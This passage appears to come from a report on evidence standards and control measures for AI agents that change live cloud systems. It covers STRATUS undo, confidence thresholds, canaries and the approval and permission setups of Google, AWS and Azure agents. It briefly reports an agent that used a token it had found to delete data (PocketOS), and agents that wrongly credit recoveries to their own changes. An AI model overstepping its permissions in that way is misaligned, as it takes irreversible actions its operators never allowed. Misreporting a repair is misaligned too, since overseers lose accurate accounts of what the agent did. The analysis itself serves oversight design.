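In the coding results, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher across all the models and methods. A rule that stopped work below 0.7 would have let most failures through. New faults are a particular problem, because the rule helps only if the model reports low confidence on faults it can't handle. The models in CloudIR-Bench declined to answer only 3% of the time.

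Halting a model whenever its confidence is low can also stop good work. With a cut-off of 30%, a company using Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have ended many runs that were going to succeed. The right cut-off also differs between systems. Henry and colleagues set 0.70 on their computed score as the limit for accepting a diagnosis automatically, but no case scored above 0.625, so applying the limit would have sent every case to a person.

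These failures waste time, while wrongly trusting high confidence can lead to data loss. A company can therefore start with a stop rule before it has many outcomes, as long as the gate still sets the required evidence. It should then check whether the stopped recommendations are worse than the rest. In the record of 200, a rule that escalated every recommendation stated at 0.6 confidence would send engineers 100 of them, half of which were right.

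### Letting calibrated confidence count

The remaining policy lets confidence help justify a change once the company has compared that confidence with outcomes for the same class of change. It is the most demanding of the three policies, and the only one under which the recoverable deletions at 70% would go ahead.

An agent's average accuracy can hide poor performance on new faults. Chen and colleagues studied a year of Microsoft email incidents, a quarter of which had a cause in a new category. If an agent stating 0.9 confidence were right 78% of the time on familiar causes and 46% on new ones, its average accuracy across that mix would be 70%. After a database migration, when many faults are new, its accuracy could be much closer to 46%. PACE-LM's sufficiency question addresses this risk because a model that finds no relevant history should lower its confidence. A company can also temporarily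 stop using the calibrated confidence score after a major change to its systems.

A new model makes the old correction unreliable. In the coding study, estimates after review were 39 points too high for GPT-5.2-Codex and 55 points too high for Gemini 3 Pro. Subtracting 39 points would leave Gemini's estimates 16 points too high and Claude's 5 points too low. New tools or a new prompt could also change the size of the error, so the company would need to check the correction after each update.

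The shortage of outcomes is probably the hardest obstacle. If 70 of 100 recommendations made with a stated confidence of 0.9 were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%. That range includes the 67% threshold for the recoverable deletion, so 100 outcomes aren't enough to tell whether the deletion is worth making. Distinguishing 70% from 67% would take about 900 outcomes. At five such recommendations a week, collecting them would take more than three years, and the company would almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

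Checking recommendations against the rollback's 9% threshold takes far fewer outcomes, but the confidence makes no difference there because recommendations stated at 0.6 also pass. Confidence would be more useful if it better separated right recommendations from wrong ones. If those stated at 0.9 were right 95% of the time and those stated at 0.6 were right 40% of the time, about 20 outcomes in each group would usually be enough to show that the first group is above 67% and the second is below it. A company deciding whether to use an agent's confidence should therefore look at its AUROC, which measures this separation, before its ECE.

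Replaying old incidents, as Cloud-OpsBench does with recorded faults, can speed up the count by letting a new model diagnose hundreds of past cases in days. Marking the answers by hand would be slow, but a judge model that knows the confirmed causes can do much of it. SREGym gives such a judge nine yes-or-no questions about each diagnosis, and Clark and colleagues compared its verdicts with an expert's on 100 diagnoses. The judge can't approve a live diagnosis, because engineers haven't yet established the cause.

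Replays measure only the diagnosis. To learn whether changes work, the company has to make them. If it acts only on recommendations with a stated confidence of 0.9, it never finds out how those at 0.6 would have turned out. The company will collect these outcomes fastest for changes that are frequent and easy to undo, where acting on uncertain recommendations is less risky.

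## STRATUS: trying a change that can be undone

A company that can reliably reverse a change needs less evidence before making it, because it can find out whether the change works by trying it. Being able to undo a change lowers H, the harm from a wrong change, in the threshold formula. Suppose the checkout rollback saves 30 minutes if it is right but locks customers out of their accounts if it is wrong. If an engineer needs an hour to notice and reverse the mistake, H is 60 minutes and the agent must be 67% certain. If software reverses it within three minutes, H is at most 3 minutes and 9% certainty is enough.

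Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system that repairs cloud failures without human help. It tries a fix, measures the result and undoes the fix if the cloud service has got worse. They don't consider it essential to find the root cause before a repair, since engineers can move work off a faulty machine without knowing which part of it failed.

### Four agents and one rule

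STRATUS has a detection agent that spots the failure and a diagnosis agent that looks for the faulty component and the cause. Both can only read data. A mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent reverses it if necessary. A fixed program, not a language model, decides which agent runs next.

The mitigation agent records the state of the system, then runs up to 20 commands as one transaction, a group of steps that STRATUS keeps or discards as a whole. Afterwards it compares the severity of the failure with the severity before the repair:

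μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service-level agreements (promises about speed or availability), and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a total outage counts as infinitely severe. The repair stays if μ is no higher than before; otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. Chen and colleagues call this rule Transactional No-Regression.

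In one example from the STRATUS paper, a failure starts at a severity of 15. The agent shuts down a service to upgrade it, which raises severity to 22. Patching and restarting the service then lowers severity to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, the agent installs a faulty image, and severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30. STRATUS undoes the change, and severity returns to 15.

A repair that is kept leaves severity no higher than before, a reversed repair restores the earlier severity, and reading data doesn't change it. This guarantees that severity between repairs never exceeds its starting level, though it can during a repair. Chen and colleagues describe the severities of 24 and 30 as hidden because the other agents don't see them, but customers would.

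The guarantee also covers only what the formula counts. With equal weights, the slow checkout might score 2, for one alert and one broken agreement. If the rollback speeds up checkout but locks customers out, the score is still 2, for a login alert and a broken login agreement, so STRATUS would keep the change. If the shop didn't monitor failed logins, severity would appear to fall to zero.

### What the guarantee assumes

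STRATUS depends on three assumptions. The first is that only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS can enforce this among its own agents, but engineers and other software can also change the system. If an engineer fixed the fault while the mitigation agent was working, the fix could be wrongly attributed to the agent, and an undo could reverse the engineer's fix. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a paper on agents that work across several systems, treats this as an open problem when several agents write to the same system.

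The second assumption is that an undo restores the earlier state exactly. Before each command, STRATUS saves the state of the object the command will change. To undo a repair, it restores the saved states in reverse order. Kubernetes makes this easier because it continually adjusts the running system to match a stored description, so restoring the description is often enough.

STRATUS refuses any command that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This rule would have stopped the PocketOS deletion only if the agent had no other way to send commands, but that agent had found a token that worked directly on Railway's API. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that changes to data inside applications and effects on outside systems are still difficult to undo perfectly.

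The third assumption is the cap on commands, which limits how long a half-finished repair can last. A tight cap also reduces how many problems STRATUS solves. Across all types of AIOpsLab problem, it solved none with a limit of three steps and about 54% with a limit of ten. Raising the limit above 15 brought little further improvement.

A company that relies on undo therefore still needs evidence before the change that the undo works and that its monitoring would detect the harm. It can gather this evidence long before an incident.

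### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab (13 repair problems) and ITBench (18), two benchmarks that inject faults into live test systems. They also tested versions with parts of the mechanism removed. Every version in the table used GPT-4o, and the figures are the percentage of problems repaired.

| Version | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4 | 11.1 |
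| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1 | 50.0 |
| STRATUS, retries with undo | 69.2 | 50.0 |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2 | 9.2 |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS repaired nine of 13 problems with undo and three without it. Chen and colleagues explain that a failed repair tends to damage the system further, so the next attempt starts from a worse state. With so few problems, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20 if undo had no effect.

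On ITBench, undo made no difference to the score. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the affected pods cleared the alerts because the injected fault did not persist after the restart, and a restart leaves little to undo. The agent also noticed many of its mistakes, such as an image name it had invented, and corrected them on the next attempt. Chen and colleagues point out that removing undo could leave damage that triggers no alert and so would not count in the benchmark.

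The first plan worked in only two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems. At that rate, a single attempt is worth making only if a wrong change does less than about 18% as much harm as a right one does good. If a successful repair saves 30 minutes, a wrong change must add less than about five and a half. STRATUS can tolerate poor first plans because it expects to undo them, but it took 13.5 minutes per problem on average, compared with just over one minute for the version limited to a single attempt. It retried at least once in more than 80% of problems and at least five times in more than 30%.

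The results support acting before the diagnosis is certain. On a separate set of AIOpsLab problems, STRATUS identified the root cause 34.6% of the time, about half its success rate for repairs.

### Newer agents on SREGym

Diagnosis remains hard for models newer than GPT-4o. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), which tests diagnosis but not repair, reported in May that frontier models scored below 50%.

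Clark and colleagues, several of whom also worked on STRATUS, ran the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 90 problems in SREGym. It repaired 78.5% of faults but correctly diagnosed only 61.5%. It averaged 3.8 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong, compared with 1.9 when it was right, so trial and error partly made up for the wrong diagnoses.

Clark and colleagues credit STRATUS's high repair rate to undo and retry, but they don't report results for STRATUS without undo. Claude Code, a general coding agent, used the same model without STRATUS's undo system and had a repair rate of 75.6%. When they added noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, STRATUS's repair rate fell to 61.1%, often because the agent ran out of time, while Claude Code's was 76.3%. Undo may matter less with a model that makes fewer mistakes or corrects them itself, but the agents differ in too many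 other ways to be sure. The repair rate also doesn't measure the damage from failed attempts, which undo is supposed to limit.

The highest score so far comes from a vendor, Cognition. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) claims that the company's operations agent both diagnosed and repaired 100% of the faults in SREGym-Lite. This small version of the benchmark has 21 faults, according to *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026).

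### What an undo can't restore

A scheme cited in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) classifies an agent's actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible. Repeating an idempotent action has no further effect. After a reversible action, the agent can restore the earlier state. A compensable action can't be undone, but another action can make up for it, as a refund does for a wrong charge. The agent can neither undo an irreversible action nor make up for it.

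Many actions that matter to customers fall into the last two grades:

- **Deleted data** comes back only if a usable copy exists, and a backup lacks everything written since someone made it.
- **Sent messages** stay sent. The shop can email a correction to customers whose orders it wrongly cancelled, but some will already have bought elsewhere.
- **Leaked secrets** stay known. Replacing a password prevents further use of it but doesn't recover what an intruder has already copied.
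- **Customers' lost time** is gone, including the minutes that a failed repair adds to an outage.

Even a change to a configuration file can be hard to undo cleanly. If the new version of the checkout stores orders in a new format, the old version may be unable to read those orders after a rollback. Restoring the database to its earlier state would erase them.

Undoing a change is harder when one task touches several systems. *Tracking State Footprints* gives the example of an agent that edits files, inserts records into a database, updates configuration and calls a web service. It proposes attaching one identifier to every step, so that a controlling program can restore a saved version where one exists and run a compensating action where none does. It leaves open when the program should undo everything and when it should let the agent repair a half-finished task.

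Some companies decide what to let AI do based on whether the action can be undone. According to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, Junghun Kim, an engineer at the game publisher Krafton, said in June 2026 that AI can still misjudge incidents and that actions that are hard to roll back are too risky. Krafton uses AI to assist its engineers, who remain responsible for the response.

### When the fault clears by itself

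Trying a change provides evidence only if the agent can tell whether the change caused the improvement. Many faults end without repair, for instance when a traffic peak passes or a crashed pod restarts. The noise in SREGym imitates this with disturbances that each last two minutes. An agent that restarts a service during one of them will see the symptoms disappear and may conclude that the restart worked.

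Undo doesn't protect against this mistake, because severity really has fallen. STRATUS stops when the alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and the system's components are healthy. All three conditions would also hold if the fault had ended by itself, and the unnecessary change would then stay in place.

Retrying makes a false success more likely. If a fault has a 10% chance of clearing by itself during each attempt, it has a 65% chance of doing so within ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), the most that STRATUS makes. If it does, the agent will credit the last change it tried.

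The agent could reverse the change to see whether the fault returns. That would be strong evidence, but it would expose customers to the fault again. Checking the suspected defect directly is safer. SREGym counts a repair as successful only if the injected fault is gone and the system is healthy, so an agent can't pass just by silencing an alert. A company doesn't know the true fault in advance, but its agent can at least confirm that the setting it suspected has changed and keep monitoring the system after the alert clears.

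A correct change can also appear to fail. SREGym includes overloads that continue after their trigger has gone, because retries of failed requests keep the system busy. An agent has to fix the settings behind the overload and then restart the services to clear the backlog. If it corrected only one setting, saw no improvement and reversed the correction, it would undo a necessary part of the repair.

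### Plans, dry runs and staging tests

A company can also try a change outside its live system. Terraform and similar tools compare the company's configuration files with their record of the running system, then produce an infrastructure plan that lists every resource they would create, alter or destroy. The plan is good evidence of whether a change would do harm. For example, if an agent means to enlarge a database and the plan lists it for replacement, the tool would delete the database and create an empty one.

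A plan leaves out resources that the tool doesn't manage, such as a server that an engineer set up by hand. It can't show whether the cloud provider will have enough capacity when the change runs, and it goes out of date if someone alters the system in the meantime.

STRATUS instructs its agent to use Kubernetes' dry run where it can. The agent sees the simulated result and can then proceed, adjust the command or cancel it. Google requires dry runs for its own operations agents. Dry runs catch invalid settings, but a change that names a nonexistent image can pass one and then fail immediately on the live system, because Kubernetes doesn't fetch an image until it starts a pod.

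A staging test would catch that error, because the new version has to start, read its configuration and complete a purchase. Staging is also the best place to test the undo, which STRATUS otherwise assumes will work. A team can make the change, add some orders, reverse the change and check that the orders are still there.

But staging copies are usually smaller than production and get less traffic. If the shop's copy has two checkout servers and its own database, the servers request 80 connections in total after the connection limit is rolled back, and the test passes. This doesn't test what happens when 60 servers share a database with the login service.

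### Canary releases

A canary release tests a change on the live system with a small share of the traffic. The shop might send 1% of checkout requests to servers with the old configuration file and the rest to servers with the new one. Software compares errors and response times in the two groups. If the changed group does no worse, the software sends it more traffic, perhaps 10%, then 50%, then all of it. If the changed group does worse, the software sends its traffic back to the unchanged servers.

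Comparing two groups of servers at the same moment largely solves the problem of faults that clear by themselves. If a traffic peak passes, both groups speed up. If only the servers with the old file speed up, the cause is probably the file or the restart that came with it. Restarting the other servers without changing their file would show which. A canary also limits the damage from a bad change, since even a change that breaks every request sent to the canary affects only 1% of requests.

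However, a rare fault takes time to show up in a small share of traffic. If checkout handles 1,000 requests a minute, a canary with 1% of the traffic receives ten. A fault that affects one request in 100 has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 requests (0.99³⁰⁰), so the shop would have to watch for half an hour to be reasonably sure of seeing it.

A canary can also miss harm that depends on scale, as the one-server trial of the checkout rollback would have. If the software compared only response times, it would keep extending the rollback to more servers until the database ran out of connections. If it also tracked connections, it could detect that each rolled-back server was adding as many as 30 and stop before the limit.

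Some changes can't be tested on a small scale. An agent can't delete 1% of a storage volume to see what breaks, and a permissions edit on a shared account applies to everything that uses the account.

### How many clean trials are enough

A long run of trials without a failure never proves that failures can't happen, but it does limit how common they can be. If each trial fails with probability r and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run satisfies

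(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n when r is small,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. It puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate near 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 21 | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,080 | 0.28% | 0.28% |

Cognition's perfect score on 21 faults is therefore compatible with an agent that fails on about one fault in eight. Running each fault several times would add less evidence than testing the same number of different faults, because repeated runs of the same fault are not independent.

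The threshold for the permanent deletion was 99.7%, or more exactly, at most one wrong deletion in 361. A team therefore needs roughly 1,080 trials without a failure, about three times 361. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 1,710 trials.

If a canary handles 10,000 requests without an error, the change probably breaks fewer than three requests in 10,000 under those conditions. But the whole canary is only one trial of whether the agent recommends good changes. Three hundred requests from a single customer's faulty app, or from one quiet night, are also much weaker evidence than 300 independent trials.

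The safest way to collect trials of deletions is to make the deletions recoverable. The shop could hold every deleted volume for 48 hours and count how often someone needs one back. At five deletions a week, collecting 1,080 trials would take more than four years, and a mistake that nobody noticed within 48 hours would wrongly count as a success. Making the 48-hour hold a permanent policy would use some storage, but the shop could then accept a deletion at 67% certainty.

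## Google, Amazon and Microsoft: the conditions set for their own operations agents

The three largest cloud companies all have agents that can change live systems, so each has had to decide when those agents may act. Google has published the most about its own. Papapanagiotou and colleagues (2026) describe an agent called AI Operator that investigates an alert and proposes a mitigation, a change meant to end the harm to users even if the underlying fault remains. A separate service, Actus, decides whether the change can go ahead and carries it out. Amazon and Microsoft sell agents that customers run, and leave more of these decisions to those customers.

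### How a change goes ahead at Google

AI Operator responds to an alert before any engineer does. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents, and can consult monitoring tools and playbooks. Engineers can watch its reasoning and redirect it at any step. If it can't find the cause, or the incident is outside its safe operating boundaries, it passes the incident and its findings to a person.

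Suppose AI Operator concludes that a bad release is causing errors in one cell, a group of servers. It proposes to drain the cell, which means removing it from the load balancer so that traffic goes elsewhere. It can't run the drain itself, so it sends a request to Actus, which handles it roughly like this:

1. Actus offers the agent a filtered list of tools, such as draining traffic or adding capacity. It fills in the necessary parameters and turns the request into a specific plan.
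2. It does a dry run to predict the change's result and blast radius.
3. It checks that the action targets an open incident.
4. It checks for other actions under way. Two drains that are safe separately could together overload the remaining servers.
5. It assesses the risk under current conditions. These include other incidents, releases in progress, the time of day and the service's remaining error budget, the amount of failure its team tolerates over a period.
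6. If the agent asked to act automatically but the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus downgrades the request and asks an engineer to approve it.

For a drain, Google also verifies that the other cells have enough spare capacity and limits how many such actions can run across the company. Both apply to engineers as well as agents.

At a regional peak, Actus would probably refer a drain to an engineer when it could otherwise go ahead automatically, even if the evidence for the diagnosis was the same. This fits the logic of the action threshold, because a wrong drain does more harm at a peak. But Actus deals with the greater harm by having an engineer decide, and doesn't require the agent to collect more evidence.

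Once the change is made, Actus keeps checking whether it succeeded. AI Operator waits for a set period, then stops if the alert has cleared or investigates again and forms a new plan if it hasn't. Like STRATUS, it could therefore attribute a recovery to its own change when the fault cleared by itself. If the agents become a problem, engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw permission for automatic changes across the company.

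Most of these checks test whether a change could do harm. The open incident is some evidence that something is wrong, but no check in Actus tests whether the bad release caused the errors or whether a drain will end them. A checkout rollback would pass most of the checks, since the incident is open, nobody else is changing the servers and the old file is valid. Only a capacity check that covered database connections would stop it, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe capacity checks only for drains. Google relies mainly on the agent's record in earlier tests for confidence in its diagnosis.

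### Autonomy levels and the test for promotion

Papapanagiotou and colleagues also describe what a system needs to reach each of Google's five levels of autonomy.

| Level | Who approves | Who makes the change | What a system needs to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | A person | A person | Nothing |
| 1. Assisted | A person | A person | Working tools for monitoring and investigation that teams have adopted |
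| 2. Partial autonomy | A person | Software | Greater trust that it proposes correct actions, and a safe way to carry them out |
| 3. High autonomy | Software, in defined situations | Software | High precision and reliability, with stricter proof for riskier actions |
| 4. Full autonomy | Software | Software, over several steps | The ability to manage a whole incident, including trying alternatives and undoing harmful changes |

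AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and at level 3 for minor incidents. Google lets an agent advance beyond level 2 only in specific, bounded situations, and only after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on Golden data, its term for incidents whose correct mitigation a human expert has verified.

Verifying every incident by hand would take too long, so Google sorts its test labels into three grades. Automatic rules produce the Bronze labels, programs produce the Silver labels, and experts verify the Gold labels, which Google uses to calibrate the Silver ones. Errors in the labels distort the agent's score. If one label in ten were wrong, a perfect agent would appear to be right only 90% of the time. Google regularly has experts review a varied sample of incidents to estimate the agent's true precision.

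Every night, Google tests its agents on recent real incidents. A judge model grades the reasoning, the course of the investigation and the tool calls. A fixed program then scores the final mitigation. It counts the mitigation as correct only if it matches the verified one exactly, including the name and version of the software. An agent that recommends a "rollback" without naming the version gets no credit. ARGUS's recommendation of the wrong image registry would also fail this test.

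The program reports precision, the share of proposed mitigations that are correct, and recall, the share of needed mitigations that the agent found. An agent that proposes a change only in the clearest cases can have high precision and low recall. This is the better combination for automatic action, because people can handle the incidents the agent leaves alone.

Exact matching may score an agent as wrong for proposing a change that would have ended the incident but that the engineers didn't use. Scoring a useless change as correct is more dangerous, and this can happen when the label is wrong. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, Google's software suggests which action ended it, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. The answer becomes a Gold label. An engineer who restarted a service just as a traffic peak passed might accept "restart" as the mitigation,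 and the test would then score agents as correct for proposing a restart that wouldn't have helped. A tired engineer may also accept a suggestion without reading it closely.

Even so, this is a much better test than asking whether an agent's report sounds convincing, because it checks the part of the recommendation that somebody would carry out against a correct answer the agent didn't supply.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the success rate Google requires of an agent, the number of incidents it must cover or how long "sustained" is. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 correct mitigations in a row to show, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 1%. Google may see that many incidents of a common type, but probably not of a rare one.

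### What Google does with confidence

Google requires its agents to log their confidence in each decision, the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered and their reasons for choosing an action. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't list confidence among Actus's checks, and the risk assessment they describe uses the state of production. If their description is complete, Actus would treat a drain proposed with 60% confidence the same as one proposed with 99%.

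Google's Investigation Dashboards run more than a hundred specialised checks and assemble the evidence for an engineer. Once a dashboard has identified a "high-confidence root cause", it makes remedies from the playbooks available to run. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define "high" or explain where the confidence comes from. The confidence could be a model's rating of its own answer or a score calculated from the checks, and only the second would resemble an evidence label.

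### Google's results

Google reports that showing engineers an AI-written hypothesis about an incident's cause shortened the average time to mitigate it by 10% in an A/B test, which compared incidents handled with and without the hypothesis. It also reports that the dashboards shortened this time by about 44% for the incidents they support. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe how they made the second comparison, so the incidents with dashboards may have been easier to begin with.

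These figures partly reflect the harm from errors, since an engineer who follows a wrong hypothesis takes longer to end the incident. However, both tools inform people and leave the decision to them. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Google doesn't report how often its diagnoses or mitigations were wrong, or how many requests Actus downgraded. The account describes one success and one failure. In the failure, the agent misidentified the cause and didn't end the incident, and the judge model filed a bug with a plan for improving the agent.

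### AWS DevOps Agent

Amazon's AWS released its DevOps Agent for general use in March 2026 (AWS, *Document history*). A support ticket or an alarm can start an investigation automatically. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, the agent records its findings, a timeline of events, the recent code changes it reviewed, and the metrics, logs and traces it analysed.

Since August, engineers have also had a short summary that updates during the investigation. AWS's *What's new* lists its contents as current impact, suspected cause, next steps, key metrics, tasks, mitigation actions and supporting evidence, with no mention of confidence. Engineers can see what the agent relied on, but AWS doesn't state a minimum standard for that evidence.

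AWS says that the agent's mitigation plans include steps to resolve the incident, confirm that the fix worked and reverse the change if necessary. Stakpak, a software vendor, tested the agent for its *AWS DevOps Agent Review* (2026) and received a plan with exact commands, validation steps and rollback options. Such a plan meets two of the conditions for a usable runbook step, a test of success and a way to undo the change. An engineer still has to check that the test would detect harm elsewhere, such as failed logins after the checkout rollback.

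The agent's review of new code before release has five possible outcomes, including "Insufficient Data" for when it lacks evidence. The same outcome would be useful for mitigation plans.

#### Permission for each change

Until August 2026, the agent could investigate but not change a customer's systems. It can now carry out "directed actions", which an operator explicitly asks for, although actions that create or modify anything are off by default. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, quotes AWS's rules and tests the feature. Several limits apply at once:

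- The customer gives the agent a role, which sets the most it could ever do.
- AWS keeps a list of supported operations, and the agent can't perform any others.
- An operator must approve every change. The agent then receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and the resources it affects.
- The agent refuses to delete resources, change the boundaries on its own permissions or pass a role to another service, even if the operator approves.

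The agent's role can grant very broad permissions, so the other limits matter. The ready-made policy in AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* allows almost everything except managing accounts, identities and credentials. Each approval applies only to one specific paused request, according to AWS's *ApprovalAction*.

Takayama tried the feature on two staged faults. In the first, Takayama had removed the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent's plan included adding an inbound rule, which the role allowed, but the agent couldn't add it because the operation wasn't on AWS's list. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for permission to add it, Takayama approved, and the application recovered.

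Two trials can't show how reliable the agent is, but the first shows a drawback of controlling agents through permissions. The list blocked a change that would probably have restored the service, however good the evidence for it was. AWS may have left the operation out because a careless firewall rule can expose a database to the internet. A limit based on evidence could block careless rules but allow the agent, for example, to restore a rule that had existed an hour earlier.

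An AWS customer can also automate everything up to the final approval. AWS describes a pipeline that sends a finished mitigation plan to Kiro, its coding tool. Kiro writes the code change and proposes it in a pull request, which somebody reviews before it takes effect. Approving the request deploys the fix, and AWS calls this approval "the only human touchpoint". The reviewer therefore has to judge the diagnosis, the choice of fix and the code in one decision. If the diagnosis is wrong, the code may implement the wrong fix correctly, so checking the code alone may not reveal the mistake.

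AWS says customers and partners who tried the preview reported 94% accuracy in finding root causes. That figure doesn't measure how often the fixes worked.

### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two main settings for its Azure SRE Agent. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for approval, which only an SRE Agent Administrator can give. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and then reports what it did. In Review mode, the agent still takes some other actions, such as sending emails, without approval unless the customer adds controls.

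The defaults are easy to misread because the agent as a whole starts in Review mode, but an incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a type of incident, starts in Autonomous mode and overrides the agent's setting. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so a customer setting up a plan for production has to change the default to follow that advice. In an earlier update in October 2025, Microsoft had promised that by default the agent would never change Azure resources without explicit human approval.

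A new agent can't do much damage in either mode because it starts with read-only permission. If it lacks the permission for a change, it asks a person for temporary access. The default matters once a customer has granted the agent broader rights.

Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* gives an example of the evidence that comes with a proposal. At 3:47 a.m. an application is using 94% of its memory. The agent recommends a restart and lists three observations:

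- Memory use has climbed since 1:30.
- There have been no recent deployments.
- A restart resolved a similar problem in January.

The agent restarts the application after approval, finds memory use at 42% and reports the incident resolved.

This evidence doesn't establish a cause. A steady climb in memory use without a new deployment could mean that the program has a memory leak, where it keeps memory it no longer needs, or that it is handling more work than usual. A restart would lower memory use in either case, but the climb could resume within hours. The agent has ended the immediate danger, but it is too strong to call the problem "resolved".

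An agent needs very little certainty to recommend a restart, though. Suppose the application would otherwise crash and stay down for 20 minutes, and a restart interrupts it for one. A correct restart saves 19 minutes and an unnecessary one loses one minute, so restarting is worthwhile if the chance that it's needed is above 5%. The three observations are probably enough for that. They would be far too weak to justify a change that was hard to undo, but Microsoft doesn't require stronger evidence for such changes.

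Microsoft's agent never runs delete or remove commands, or any command for Key Vault, where Azure customers store passwords and keys. It also can't modify a resource that has a read-only lock. But it can run almost any other Azure command its permissions allow, including one that grants somebody a new role. AWS's ready-made policy rules out most changes of that kind.

Both products would have blocked the PocketOS deletion, unless the agent could reach the storage another way. Microsoft's agent checks whether a fix worked, but the company's description of the process includes no step for reversing a change. A restart doesn't need one, but to reverse a machine resize or a configuration edit, an engineer would need to know the earlier setting.

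### The three agents compared

| | Google AI Operator | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown | The agent's reasoning at each step | Suspected cause, key metrics and supporting evidence | Observations and similar past incidents |
| Checks before a change | Dry run, open incident, other changes, current risk | AWS's list of operations and the agent's own limits | Permissions, locks and blocked commands |
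| Check afterwards | Whether the alert clears within a set period | Validation steps in the plan | Whether the fix worked |
| If the change fails | A new investigation and another mitigation | Steps to reverse it | No reversal step described |
| Who approves | An engineer, for critical operations and risky requests | An operator, for every directed action | An administrator, in Review mode |
| What can run unattended | Mitigations for minor incidents | Investigations and mitigation plans | Permitted changes, in Autonomous mode |
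| Confidence | Logged, with no stated role in Actus | Not listed in the summary | Absent from the example proposals |

All three companies specify what an agent may do in more detail than what it must know first. Google comes closest to setting an evidence standard, because an agent has to match verified mitigations before it can act automatically. But that standard applies to the agent's overall record on a type of incident, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent has looked up the right facts in the current incident.

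### What an approver adds

Approval makes a recommendation more reliable only if the approver knows or notices something the agent missed. For example, the engineer on call at the online shop might remember that the database moved that morning. Approval also delays the change and makes a named person accountable for it, and at AWS it limits the agent's credentials to one operation. These protections work even if the approver hasn't read the proposal, but they don't make the diagnosis more likely to be right.

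Showing the approver more evidence may not improve their decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested something similar by having people judge the tone of product reviews and answer questions from a law school admissions test, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. People did better with the model's help than they or the model did alone. Adding explanations of the model's answers didn't improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the answers, whether they were right or wrong.

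The effect may be smaller for operations engineers, who have more expertise than those participants and more to lose. But the proposals in Azure's examples also give a recommendation followed by reasons in its favour. An agent that has settled on the wrong cause can usually still list some true observations. For the checkout rollback, it could cite the timed-out requests, the 14:00 push and the runbook, and each would make the unsafe change look better supported.

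Later research suggests that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. How often they followed wrong advice depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were, and on the reward for a right answer. Participants seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the possible gain.

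On that account, an engineer at three in the morning is more likely to check a number than read a long record of an agent's reasoning. Google's tool for adding context to alerts, which has about two minutes to gather facts, helps by linking each finding to source data that the engineer can open. A good approval request would also show the fact most likely to count against the change. For the checkout rollback, one line about the database's connection limit would be enough.

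#### How much certainty approval can add

In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The earlier example had 1,000 proposals from an operations agent, 700 right and 300 wrong. If the approver rejected wrong proposals at that rate and never rejected a right one, about 259 of the 300 wrong proposals would still be approved.

| Wrong proposals the approver rejects | Chance that an approved proposal is right |
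|---|---|
| None | 70.0% |
| 5% | 71.1% |
| 13.6% | 73.0% |
| 50% | 82.4% |
| 90% | 95.9% |
| 99.4% | 99.7% |

At a catch rate of 13.6%, approval adds only three percentage points. To justify the permanent deletion in the earlier calculation, the approver would have to catch more than 99% of wrong proposals. Engineers who know the system may do much better than the testers, but a flawed proposal can be harder to spot than a dangerous command, as it was for the two ARGUS raters. Azure requires the approver to be an administrator, which ensures authority but not knowledge of the service.

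The number of approval requests also matters, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands late in a long session. AWS asks for approval of every change, including trivial ones. Google lets minor mitigations go ahead and has engineers review only critical operations and requests that Actus rates as risky, which should leave them more attention for each one. But this means software selects which requests people see, so a mistake that doesn't raise the risk score never reaches an engineer.

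#### When approvals become a reason to stop asking

Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode and observe the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks. If they consistently approve its fixes for a type of incident, they can then switch that type to Autonomous mode. This sensibly limits automatic action to familiar cases, but consistent approval depends on how carefully people review the fixes as well as on how good the fixes are.

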